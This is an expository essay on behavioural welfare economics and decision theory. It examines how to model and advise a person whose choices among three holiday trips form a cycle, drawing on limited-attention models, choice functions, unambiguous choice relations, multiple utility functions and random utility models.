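Even a single model may explain the same choices in several ways. Each version of a limited-attention model combines an ordering with a list of what the person notices on every menu. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* lists every version that fits Mira's pattern of choices: 11 of the limited-attention model with Masatlioglu and colleagues' condition, six with the condition about crowded menus, and 12 of the shortlist method.

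With four options, there are about 630 million combinations of an ordering and a list of what someone notices. The study uses constraint programming, in which a researcher writes down the conditions a solution must meet and software eliminates whole groups of candidates at once. The argument about Mira's shortlist works the same way, since each choice rules out some possible criteria before we test any of them.

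The study narrows the list by giving priority to versions closer to ordinary rational choice. If two versions have the same ordering, and in one the person notices at least as much on every menu and more on at least one, the study discards the other. For shortlists, priority goes to criteria that compare more pairs of options.

For Mira, this reduces the 11 versions to three and the six to three, one for each ordering. It therefore settles what she noticed under each ordering but not which ordering is hers. The rule also assumes that people notice as much as their choices allow, and the choices provide no evidence for that.

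The study then applies the models to two online experiments in which knitters chose among patterns. In the first, 277 people chose from all 11 menus of four dresses, and 195 of them were perfectly consistent. In the second, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 menus of five ponchos, and 169 were consistent. The study tested how many of the remaining participants each model could explain without any errors, and compared them with simulated people who chose at random:

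| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded menus | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlist, transitive criteria | 5% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |

The limited-attention model can explain the choices of everyone in the poncho experiment, but it can also explain those of every random chooser, so its success there isn't evidence for the model. The experiment left out the ten menus of three ponchos, which put fewer limits on what people could be assumed to have noticed. The shortlist method explains few people's choices, but it would rarely explain a random chooser's, so its successes are better evidence.

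For each person whose dress choices the limited-attention model explains, an average of 1,932 versions of the model fit. The selection rule reduces that average to eight, and leaves only one version for two participants. In the poncho experiment, about 79 versions per person still remain after selection.

If we instead allow a few mistakes and look for the ordinary orderings closest to each person's choices, we find about 1.5 per person on average, usually with only one or two choices left unexplained. For 68% of the inconsistent dress choosers and 80% of the inconsistent poncho choosers, an ordinary ordering fits their choices better than it would probably fit random ones. No participant passes this test under either attention model. For these data, a single ordering with a couple of slips is usually more informative than a model of attention that explains every choice. Some of these people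 may still have overlooked options in the way the models describe, so the slips weren't necessarily random.

The choice of model can also change how much harm we think a policy does. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) compares two explanations of why some people stop buying a product when its price rises. One is that people have different tastes and pay full attention. The other is that they have the same tastes, but each person ignores anything above a certain price.

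Suppose the price rises from $10 to $11 and some customers stop buying. If they were paying full attention, the product was worth at most $11 to them, so each has lost at most $1. If instead everyone has the same tastes, and a few attentive customers keep buying until the price reaches $20, the product is worth $20 to everyone. Those who stopped noticing it at $11 have then each lost $10. Patel proves that whenever a standard version of the full-attention explanation fits the data, the inattention explanation fits too, and never implies smaller losses.

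### Could brain data settle it?

If several models fit the same choices, we could look for evidence other than choices. Suppose we accept Masatlioglu and colleagues' condition, and a camera shows that Mira read about the city before choosing from the full menu. That rules out C-A-B, which requires her to have overlooked the city. If she also read about the city before choosing the beach over it, only A-B-C remains.

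In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) examines whether brain measurements could play a similar role, using smoking as the main example. According to one theory, smokers are maximising stable preferences over their whole lives and make no mistake. According to another, cues such as the sight of a cigarette temporarily weaken their long-term goals. Both theories can predict the same smoking, response to expected price rises and stated wish to quit. But they imply different prediction errors, the differences between the outcomes a person expects and those she gets. Activity in dopamine neurons seems to reflect these errors, so brain data could in principle distinguish between the theories.

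Most of the evidence so far comes from animals and from people looking at smoking cues in a scanner. Zhu points out that it doesn't identify prediction errors in actual decisions to buy cigarettes.

Even perfect measurements would leave a gap. In the second theory, a smoker acts on a mixture of two utilities,

λ × (long-run utility) + (1 − λ) × (short-run utility),

where λ falls when there is a cue. Suppose a cigarette has a long-run utility of −3 and a short-run utility of 5. When λ is 0.8, the mixture is −1.4 and he doesn't smoke. When a cue reduces λ to 0.4, it is 1.8 and he does. Hiding the cigarettes therefore stops him from smoking, which is a gain of 3 by his long-run utility and a loss of 5 by his short-run utility.

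To say whether the smoker is better off, we have to decide which utility counts. Zhu argues that this decision affects only our evaluation of the policy, not what the smoker does or what happens in his brain. The data are equally likely whichever standard we choose, so they can't be evidence for one over the other. Even a scanner that measured λ and both utilities exactly would not change this.

Zhu's policy example is the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales according to the buyer's date of birth. The government's assessment judged the policy by health outcomes, valuing each additional year of life in good health at £70,000, and used no brain measurements. Brain data might have strengthened its account of why teenagers start smoking, but the government needed a separate argument for choosing health as the standard.

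The same question would arise if we learned that Mira had overlooked the city. Perhaps the agent forgot to mention it, and she would be grateful to hear about it. Or perhaps she skips the pages on city breaks because she finds cities tiring. Masatlioglu and colleagues allow that what a person ignores may partly reflect what she prefers. If so, choosing the city for Mira because she would have picked it with full attention might not help her.

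## Can a preference be a function from options to responses?

We can look for an ordering behind Mira's choices by describing her options more finely, correcting the choices, or working out what she overlooked. We could instead treat her preference as the whole rule that assigns a choice to each menu. Her preference is then the full list of her four choices: the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, the city over the Alps, and the Alps from all three.

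Economists already use such rules. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a choice function, then separately assume that the person has a preference relation and always chooses the best option according to it. The proposal keeps the definition without this assumption.

### Menus, frames and probabilities

A choice function depends only on the menu, so it can't describe someone who chooses differently from the same menu when the default or the wording changes. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, therefore add the frame as a second input. They study rules c(M, f), which give the option a person chooses from the menu M in the frame f. Their examples include:

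| Frame | Rule |
|---|---|
| which option is the default | keep the default unless another option beats it by more than a certain margin |
| the order of a list | take the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is |
| how many options the person can consider | take the best of the options that come to her attention first |
| how many advertisements each option has | multiply each option's appeal by its number of advertisements and take the highest |
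| a deadline | take the best of the options she can evaluate in time |

A rule can also give the probability of choosing each option on a menu. This is useful when someone's choices vary and we can't see the frame. Suppose a traveller takes the first acceptable trip on a list, and finds the Alps and the city acceptable but not the beach. If the travel agent shuffles the list every time, the traveller will choose the Alps half the time and the city half the time. *A Model of Choice from Lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) relates rules for choosing from lists to random choice functions of this kind.

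None of these rules can be inconsistent with itself, because a function gives one response to each input, and responses to different inputs are answers to different questions. Mira's choice of the Alps from the full menu conflicts with her choice of the city over the Alps only if we assume that removing the beach shouldn't matter. That assumption is about how her choices ought to fit together, and it isn't part of the rule. All 24 choice functions on three trips therefore count as preferences, including the 18 that no ordering explains.

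If a person responds to the same input in two different ways, we can include whatever changed in the frame, or have the function return probabilities instead of single responses. One of these will always work, so we learn nothing about her from her consistency, just as when we redescribe the options. This fits Sen's view that we can't judge consistency from choices alone. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) questions his further claim that every formal consistency condition has exceptions, but supports his view that such a condition is compelling only if we assume something about the person's preferences.

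### Why keep the whole rule?

Summarising choices in a ranking can throw away information that we need to predict them. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. Suppose there are three options. If we ignore his mood, we see him take either option from any pair, but never the middle option from the full menu. No transitive ranking explains this, because it would have to put another option above the middle one, and then he would never take the middle one when only those two were available. With his mood as an input, we can predict every choice.

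A rule can also include concerns that depend on the menu. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, an arbitrator settles a dispute by looking at how far each party falls short of the best result she could have had. Suppose each could have got 10 and he gives them 6 each. If the settlements that gave the first party more than 6 become impossible, 6 is now the best she could get, and only the second party falls short. He therefore moves the settlement in the second party's favour, even though the original one is still available.

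In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) contrast this with a case from Sen. A woman accepts a cup of coffee with a man she has just met, but goes home when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana. She cares about what sort of person he is, which we can state without mentioning the menu. The menu matters to her only as information about him, whereas the arbitrator cares about the menu itself. If she had already known about the marijuana, the extra offer would probably have made no difference to her, but the arbitrator would still care about the lost settlements. A list of their choices would include both changes of mind but not the reasons for them.

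The proposal also doesn't require a hidden ranking. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim makes a related case for judging welfare directly by choices, without assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. But he and Antonio Rangel then derive a partial ranking from those choices.

### Decision criteria and the blue-minimising robot

Grace suggests a similar view of incoherent creatures. If a creature's "preferences" don't combine into an ordering of outcomes, she thinks the word may be misleading and leans towards calling them "decision criteria". One criterion might be to choose X when the options are X and Y, and another to choose Y when the options are Y and Z. Neither implies anything about the choice between X and Z. Mira's choices from pairs can be described this way without conflict.

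Grace mentions possible criteria that don't compare options, such as rules that map a situation directly to an action, or a noisy rule that maps options to feelings. The noisy rule could have constraints, such as choosing what feels better unless the motive is selfish. She also doubts that a genuinely incoherent creature should always want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

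But she doesn't count every rule as a preference. She tentatively suggests that it depends on whether the rule tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This matters for the robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), which moves forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An observer would probably conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

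Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If we put a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow objects and does nothing to remove the lens. A separate module with human-level intelligence would let it understand both situations, but its program would still make it fire the same way. Alexander concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

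The rule that maps scenes to the robot's responses correctly predicts what it does with the hologram and the lens, but the goal of removing blue objects does not. If any such rule counts as a preference, the robot has one. Under Grace's suggestion, the robot probably doesn't have a preference, because its actions stop reducing the amount of blue when circumstances change.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai imagined a different robot that responds to every scene as Alexander's does. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that firing at a blue cell will change its colour, and wants there to be fewer blue cells. This robot has a goal, though it concerns a grid that doesn't exist. Because both robots have the same function from scenes to responses, we can't tell from the function alone which one has a goal. Anyone who thinks that difference matters to what the robots prefer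 has to examine their internal workings.

### No standard of error

Suppose Mira means to book the Alps but clicks on the beach by accident. If her preference is whatever rule produces her responses, the click is part of her preference and can't be a mistake. The same is true of choices she makes before she has finished judging the options. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to make such choices, and a choice function doesn't distinguish a forced guess from a settled judgement.

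One reply is to count only the responses a person endorses. Another commenter on Alexander's post argued that, unlike the robot, people care about what they really want, and we can ask them. If Mira disowns her choice of the city over the Alps, her other three choices fit the ordering A-B-C, but if she endorses all four, we have no reason to correct any of them.

This gives us a standard, but it brings back a state of mind that can differ from behaviour. Mira's endorsements might also depend on how we ask for them. She might stand by her choice of the city when we ask about it alone, but disown it when we show her all four choices together. We would then have a second rule, which maps questions to endorsements, and would need some reason to trust one answer over the other.

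Sincere-sounding answers may not be enough either. Another commenter imagined a robot that, when asked what it wants, says that a wiser version of itself should decide, and then goes back to shooting at blue things. Appealing to endorsement therefore works only if the endorsement is also connected to the rest of a person's thinking and behaviour.

### Options nobody has offered

Some outcomes matter to people who never get to choose between them. Rubinstein and Salant illustrate this with a simple game, which we can adapt to two friends who book their holidays separately. Both would most like to be in the Alps together, then at the beach together, and would least like to be apart. If one friend has already booked, the other will choose the same place. Neither ever chooses between being in the Alps together and being at the beach together, because neither controls the other's booking. Yet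 we need that comparison to say that they would both be worse off at the beach.

A defender can include hypothetical menus in the rule, such as one that lets a friend book for both of them. But we can't observe choices from these menus, and the person may not be able to predict them. *Preferences are confusing* gives the example of durian, a fruit with an unusual taste. Someone who has never eaten it can guess whether she will like it from how many other foods she has liked, but she probably can't work it out by introspection. Food is an easy case because she will know as soon as she tastes it, whereas it can take months to find out whether she likes a job.

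Even ordinary menus soon become too numerous to test. A set of n options has 2ⁿ subsets. If we leave out the empty one and the n that contain a single option, 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus remain:

| Options | Menus of two or more | Time to test them all, at one a minute without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 1,013 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 2 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,793 | about 2,000 years |

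Frames make this worse, because ten options can form almost ten million different lists if their order matters. If any function is possible, we could know someone's choices from all but one of the million or so menus that twenty options can form and still be unable to predict her choice from the last. But if she has an ordering, her choices from the 190 pairs are enough to predict all the others.

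To make the rule learnable, we have to assume that it has some structure. Salant and Rubinstein show how this could work when the frame is the number of options a person can consider. They assume three things about her choices:

- If she takes a over b when she can consider only one of them, then whenever she can consider only one option, she never takes b from a menu that contains a.
- If she takes a over b when she considers both, then whenever she considers everything on a menu that contains a, she doesn't take b.
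- If we add an option that is less accessible than everything else on the menu, and she considers the same number of options as before, her choice doesn't change.

They prove that she must then have two orderings, one that determines which options she notices first and another that determines which of those she chooses. We can find both by offering her every pair twice, once when she can consider only one option and once when she can consider both. With ten options, these 90 choices are enough to predict what she will choose for all 5,110 combinations of a menu and a number of options considered.

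Mira might follow such a rule. As with the earlier models of attention, an observer can't tell from her choices alone whether her order is A-B-C or C-A-B. But an observer who also knew how many trips she considered when she chose the city over the Alps could rule out one of these orders. If she considered both, for example, she prefers the city, so her order can't be A-B-C.

This structure brings back an ordering of the options by preference, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Weaker assumptions can do the same. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) relaxes a standard consistency condition and proves that the weaker condition is equivalent to assuming that a person has preferences but doesn't fully perceive them. A defender can say that such orderings are only a compact way to write down the rule. That seems reasonable if we only want to predict her choices. It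 is less convincing if we use one of the orderings to decide what would be good for her, because we then have to explain why that one counts and the attention ordering doesn't.

### How much better is one option than another?

If two friends want different trips and can afford only one, we might want to know how much each of them cares, but a choice function specifies only which trip each would take. We may not even be able to infer from it which trip someone likes better. Suppose a traveller takes the first hotel on a list that she would rate above 7 out of 10. She may like a 10 much more than an 8, but we couldn't learn this even if we saw her choices from every possible list, because she takes whichever comes first. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner who controlled the list would still want to put the better options first.

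Choice probabilities don't solve the problem by themselves, because how often someone chooses one option over another can depend on how obvious the difference is as well as how large it is. Almost everyone would take $10 over $9 every time, though the difference matters very little to them.

The usual reply is to include numbers in the rule. In Salant and Rubinstein's model of defaults, each option has a utility, and the default gets a bonus. Suppose a traveller's utilities are 1 for the city, 2 for the beach and 4 for the Alps, and the bonus is always 1.5. If the city is the default, he won't switch to the beach, because 1 + 1.5 is more than 2. If the beach is the default, he will switch to the Alps, because 2 + 1.5 is less than 4. An observer can infer that he gains more by going from the beach to the Alps than from the city to the beach.

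The inference depends on the bonus being the same for every trip. If the city's bonus is 1.5 and the beach's is 0.5, he would make the same choices with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the two improvements would be equal. So this reply reintroduces a utility function, along with an assumption about the frame that his choices may not confirm. We could measure strength of preference with lotteries instead, but then we would have to assume something like von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which include an ordering.

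### What counts as the same option?

To write down the rule, we have to decide what belongs to the options and what belongs to the frame. Salant and Rubinstein say that a traveller's choice of holiday may depend on whether a picture of a casino table appears on the front page of a catalogue. They treat the picture as a frame because they assume it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the trips. But if the traveller takes the picture as a sign that the resort has a casino, it is information about one of her options.

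They warn that their model doesn't suit cases in which the second input changes what the person is choosing. A matchmaker who picks different men for two women isn't showing a framing effect, since each match is a different outcome. Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, note that we can sometimes treat the same thing either as a condition of choice or as a characteristic of the options, and say that their framework applies either way. That is enough if we only want to record what people do, but to advise the traveller we need to know whether the picture distracted her or told her something she wanted to know.

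Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat choosing an option from two different menus as the same act if the two cases don't differ in any feature that the person's criteria refer to. For someone who politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, taking one of two apples is the same act whether the tray also holds three pears or five. This rule avoids the emptiness of redescribing every option by its menu, but we have to know her criteria to apply it. She might care only about the last apple, or she might leave the last mango only when older people are at the table. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that their model therefore doesn't answer Sen's argument that we need to know a person's motives.

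Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent the missing information as a list of the options a norm forbids on each menu. The chosen option then has to rank highest only among the options the norm permits. If a norm forbids Mira to take the city whenever the beach is available, her choices fit the ordering C-A-B. If a different norm forbids her to take the Alps when the city is the only alternative, they fit A-B-C. If a norm forbade everything except what she takes, her choices would fit any ordering. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every norm their model allows is sensible, so we would need evidence that Mira accepts a norm before using it to explain her choices.

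## What can represent a person's preferences if no single ordering does?

The list of Mira's four choices records everything she did, but we can't use it to identify a mistake or predict what she would do if the travel agent added a fourth trip. An ordering would let us do both, but none fits her choices. Several structures fall between the list and an ordering. Each lacks something that an ordering guarantees, and they lead to different advice about where to send her.

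### Ranking only the pairs she never reverses

Mira's choices conflict over the Alps (A) and the city (C), but not over every pair. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose keeping the comparisons on which a person's choices agree and leaving the rest open. Their unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the choice is framed.

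Mira never chooses the beach (B) when she could have the Alps (A), so A is above B. She never chooses the city (C) when she could have the beach, so B is above C. But she chose the city when the only other option was the Alps, and she chose the Alps when all three were available, so A and C remain unranked.

This relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose A were above B, B above C and C above A, and we offered Mira all three trips. A's availability would rule out B, B's would rule out C, and C's would rule out A, but she has to take one of them. The same argument rules out longer cycles, as long as we know what she would choose from a menu that contains every option in the cycle. If we had only her choices from pairs, the relation would reproduce her original cycle.

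The relation doesn't have to be transitive, and Mira's isn't, since it puts the Alps above the beach and the beach above the city, but not the Alps above the city. To give advice, Bernheim and Rangel look for options that nothing else on the menu ranks above. When all three places are available, only the Alps qualify. When the beach is full, the Alps and the city both qualify.

By this standard, the option a person chooses from a menu always passes for that menu, and options she rejected can pass too. Suppose someone takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers one other flavour, but buys nothing when it offers thirty. Bernheim and Rangel allow both that buying nothing may be best for her, since that is what she did, and that strawberry may be best, since she prefers it whenever the decision is easy.

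They also prove that no other relation can rank more pairs without implying that some choice was a mistake. If another relation ranks x above y and theirs does not, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, and the other relation implies that this choice was a mistake.

They respect choices so strictly because they doubt that anyone can find out what lies behind them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of a man who splits a cash prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he would have the money without the guilt. We can't test this by letting him choose whether someone else should decide, since he would feel guilty about that choice too. Bernheim concludes that we should define welfare by choice. One could also conclude that even an unambiguous ranking may not show what would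 make someone happiest.

### How the ranking thins out

A single contrary choice removes a ranking from the relation. Suppose someone has a stable ordering but randomly takes the worse of two trips one time in ten. The chance that the relation still ranks those trips is 35% after ten choices between them and 12% after twenty. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the relation is usually coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow. By contrast, random slips of this kind affect the nearest ordering less as choices accumulate.

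Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation approaches an ordinary ordering as inconsistencies become small, where "small" refers to their size, not their frequency. Suppose arbitrary anchors can move the most a student would pay for a keyboard anywhere between $16 and $56. The relation ranks the keyboard above $10 and below $60, but doesn't rank it against $40. If the anchors moved her price only between $35 and $37, the range of prices it can't rank against the keyboard would be only $2 wide. But if she paid $500 just once in her life, that range would extend up to $500.

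The ranking also depends on what we count as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option, but the time of choosing is a fact about the chooser and therefore part of the frame. Someone who plans on Sunday to have salad for Monday's lunch, but takes cake when Monday comes, has therefore made conflicting choices about the same lunch, and the relation doesn't rank salad and cake.

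Bernheim and Rangel would recover some of the lost rankings by excluding choices that a person made while misunderstanding what was on offer. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they looked the wrong way, which does not reveal a preference for being hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding could come from psychology or neuroscience, a test of what the person knew, or her own statement.

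Bernheim and Rangel give the same reply to Masatlioglu and colleagues' objection that the relation is misleading when people overlook options, as the supermarket customer does when she visits only the first aisle. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel would take this into account if we knew that she believed she was choosing from a different menu. But we can't learn that from her purchases alone.

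Excluding choices can also bring back cycles. Suppose we learn that the travel agent forgot to mention the city when he offered Mira all three trips. If we exclude that choice, only her choices from pairs remain, and they form a cycle. We would have to offer her the full menu again, with the city clearly on it. If we learn instead that she overlooked the Alps when she chose the city, excluding that choice leaves the ordering A-B-C.

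A person can rank one option above another every time he is asked and still prefer the other. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, a person ranks four options twice, from best to worst, as c-b-a-d and then as d-b-a-c. He puts b above a both times, but his true ordering could be c-a-b-d. He would give the first report if he swapped a and b, and the second if he reversed the whole ranking. Rubinstein and Salant assume that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. They show that, under this assumption, both reports can come from the same person only if he prefers a to b.

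This result requires an unusual pair of errors, so I don't expect it to happen often. The more common danger is a mistake that a person repeats every time.

Economists still disagree about whether to start from choices or from a theory of how people make them. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for starting from a theory. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Robert Sugden's criticism of the inner rational agent. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, writes that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions. A theory of choice doesn't guarantee a fuller ranking, since the limited-attention model ranked only one pair of Mira's trips.

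### Several utility functions at once

In the special case where every menu can occur in every frame and the person maximises a utility function within each frame, the unambiguous choice relation is simple to interpret. Bernheim and Rangel prove that x is then above y exactly when every one of these functions gives x the higher number.

Unanimity is transitive, because if every utility function in a set puts A above B and B above C, every function also puts A above C. So no set of utility functions can reproduce Mira's relation, which ranks A above B and B above C but not A above C. To represent her with a set of functions, we have to assume that some of her choices were arbitrary picks between trips she couldn't rank. She has chosen both the Alps (A) and the city (C) when the other was available, so we leave those two unranked. We can then keep A above B or B above C, but not both.

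Suppose we keep A above B, and Mira cares about rest and culture but has no fixed way to trade one for the other:

| Trip | Rest | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10 | 4 |
| beach | 5 | 1 |
| city | 2 | 9 |

The Alps beat the beach for both rest and culture. The city is worse than both for rest but better for culture, so she can't rank it against them. All four of her choices are now permissible, because she never takes the beach when the Alps are available.

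Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that this kind of representation works for gambles in general. They dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. A person whose preferences satisfy the remaining axioms has a set of utility functions, and she finds one gamble at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

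The sizes of the scores matter here, as they do with a single expected utility function. Suppose we offer Mira a ticket that gives her the Alps with probability p and the city otherwise. Its expected score for rest is 10p + 2(1 − p), which is more than the beach's 5 when p is above 3/8, and its expected score for culture is always higher than the beach's. She therefore prefers the ticket to the beach when p is above 3/8, even though she can't compare the city with the beach.

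Incomplete preferences can still leave her with a trip she ranks below the one she started with. If she has the Alps and someone offers her the city, she may accept, since she ranks neither above the other. She may then swap the city for the beach for the same reason, even though she ranks the beach below the Alps. She can avoid this by refusing any trip she ranks below one she has already given up, but then her choices depend on what she has given up as well as on what she is offered.

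### Hard choices

The utility functions show which pairs of trips Mira can't rank, but they don't explain why. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Chang's argument has two steps. The first is the small-improvement test. If Mira still can't rank the Alps and the city after the agent adds a free breakfast to the Alps, the trips aren't equally good. The second step starts with a week in the Alps that is clearly worse than the city, with constant rain and no working ski lifts. We make one small improvement at a time until it becomes the trip Mira is considering. Chang argues that a small improvement like this can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. If so, the Alps and the city are still comparable at the end, and they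 must compare in a fourth way.

This step is the more doubtful one. It resembles the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, which leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Broome thinks that vagueness explains such cases, and that it may be indeterminate which trip is better without any fourth relation holding between the two.

A set of utility functions conflicts with Chang's premise because it lets one tiny step separate a clear ranking from none. If we lower both of the Alps' scores by the same amount, Mira can't rank the trips until the reduction exceeds 8, when the city becomes better on both scores. The set also fails to distinguish options that are on a par from options that can't be compared at all, since its functions disagree in both cases.

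The difference may affect what Mira should do. In Chang's view, a person who faces a hard choice can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a reason to choose it. Mira's choice of the city over the Alps might have created a preference instead of revealing one. But if she committed herself to the city before she saw the full menu, we would need another explanation for why she then took the Alps.

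### Different orderings on different occasions

We could also suppose that Mira has a complete ordering each time she chooses, but not always the same one. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler (2002) ask how many orderings we need so that every choice is the highest-ranked available option in at least one of them. Mira needs two. A-B-C explains every choice except her choice of the city over the Alps, which C-A-B explains.

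They prove that n − 1 orderings are always enough for n options. Let z be an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other n − 1 options gets an ordering that puts it first and z second. If she chooses something other than z from a menu, the ordering with that option on top explains her choice. If she chooses z, the menu must lack some other option, and the ordering with that missing option on top puts z first among those that remain.

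With three trips, two orderings can therefore explain any choice function. Of the 24 possible choice functions, six need only one ordering and the other 18 need two. Two orderings would fit Mira's choices whatever she chose, so the fit is not evidence about her. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also show that, as the number of options n grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than n − 1 orderings shrinks towards zero. Two orderings allow at most two different choices from each menu, so it would be a striking discovery if they explained someone's choices from every menu of twenty trips.

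For Mira, four different pairs of orderings work:

| Pair of orderings | What both agree on |
|---|---|
| A-B-C and C-A-B | A above B |
| A-B-C and B-C-A | B above C |
| A-B-C and C-B-A | nothing |
| A-C-B and B-C-A | nothing |

To predict her choices, we also need a rule for when she uses each ordering. With the first pair, she could use A-B-C whenever the beach is available and C-A-B otherwise. With the last pair, she could use A-C-B when both the Alps and the beach are available and B-C-A otherwise. Both rules produce the same four choices, but the first implies that she always prefers the Alps to the beach, while the second implies that she sometimes reverses her whole ranking.

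Sometimes we have independent grounds for a rule about which ordering applies. A diner who orders steak only when the restaurant also serves frog's legs may use one ordering for good kitchens and another for bad ones. In that case, the two orderings don't conflict, and we can advise him by finding out how good the kitchen is.

### A probability for each ordering

If we can't tell when a person uses each ordering, we may still be able to estimate how often she does. A random utility model does this by giving each ordering a probability, as Regenwetter and colleagues did for choices between gambles. Suppose Mira has three moods:

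| Mood | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 40% | yes | yes | no |
| C-A-B | 30% | yes | no | yes |
| B-C-A | 30% | no | yes | yes |
| Total | | 70% | 70% | 60% |

She usually chooses the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, and the city over the Alps, though she has a consistent ordering in every mood. If she draws a new mood for each menu, she will repeat all four of her original choices about 12% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

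The model can't explain every cycle of this kind. The inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues tested implies that the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2, since no ordering agrees with all three comparisons. If Mira made each of these choices 90% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, so no mixture would fit. If all three probabilities are equal, each can be at most two-thirds.

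In this example, the probabilities add up to 2, so every mood must agree with exactly two of the comparisons. Only the three orderings in the table do, and we can work out their shares from her choices. For instance, she chooses the beach over the Alps 30% of the time, and of these orderings only B-C-A produces that choice, so its share is 30%.

We usually can't recover the moods so easily. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed that when there are only three options, the choice probabilities from every menu determine the probability of each ordering, but that with four or more options they may not. Suppose one person is equally likely to have the ordering w-x-y-z or x-w-z-y, and another is equally likely to have w-x-z-y or x-w-y-z. Both choose w over x half the time and y over z half the time, and their choice probabilities also match on every other menu. But when they prefer w to x, the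 first person prefers y to z and the second prefers z to y. We can't detect this difference from separate choices, however many we observe.

We also can't be sure that the person's preferences change at all. Patel cites work by Cattaneo and colleagues showing that a person with one fixed preference and randomly varying attention can produce any choice probabilities that a random utility model can. Mira might always prefer the Alps but sometimes fail to notice them. In that case a friend booking for her should always choose the Alps, whereas if her preferences do change with her mood, he should ask how she feels first.

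### Booking a trip for Mira

Suppose the friend has to book without asking. His advice depends on which structure he uses:

| Structure | Alps or beach | Beach or city | Alps or city | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice relation | Alps | beach | either | Alps |
| Utility functions for rest and culture | Alps | either | either | Alps or city |
| A-B-C and C-A-B, with no rule for when each applies | Alps | unclear | unclear | Alps or city |
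| Three moods, 40%, 30% and 30% | Alps suit her 70% of the time | beach suits her 70% of the time | city suits her 60% of the time | Alps are her favourite 40% of the time |

If the friend wants to maximise the chance of booking the trip Mira likes best, given her three moods, he chooses the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, the city over the Alps, and the Alps from the full menu. These are the same choices Mira originally made. Someone with a clear and reasonable aim can therefore produce a cycle when he chooses for a person whose preferences vary.

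But the friend also has to decide which mood matters. Mira may be in one mood when he books, another when she travels and a third when she looks back on the holiday. The probabilities measure how often each mood occurs, but the most common mood shouldn't necessarily count the most. The unambiguous choice relation avoids this question by requiring all the moods to agree. In this example the moods disagree about every pair, so the relation wouldn't help him choose.

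### Logics that tolerate contradiction

The structures so far remove the contradiction by leaving out a comparison or by assigning conflicting comparisons to different frames, criteria or moods. But a person can feel torn at a single moment. It may be true both that Mira wants to go to the Alps and that she wants not to go.

Classical logic makes this hard to accept. Suppose she prefers going to not going, and also prefers not going to going. It seems natural to infer from the second preference that she doesn't prefer going. We can then derive any preference we like:

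1. She prefers going to the Alps.
2. So she prefers going to the Alps or she prefers sleeping at the airport.
3. She doesn't prefer going to the Alps.
4. So she prefers sleeping at the airport.

One way out is to deny that the second preference implies step 3. She would then have two opposed preferences, but saying so wouldn't be a contradiction. The other way out is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, a sentence can be both true and false. If "she prefers going to the Alps" is both, steps 2 and 3 are both true, but "she prefers sleeping at the airport" can still be false and not true. So the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4, which logicians call disjunctive syllogism, is invalid. It still works when none of the sentences involved is both true and false.

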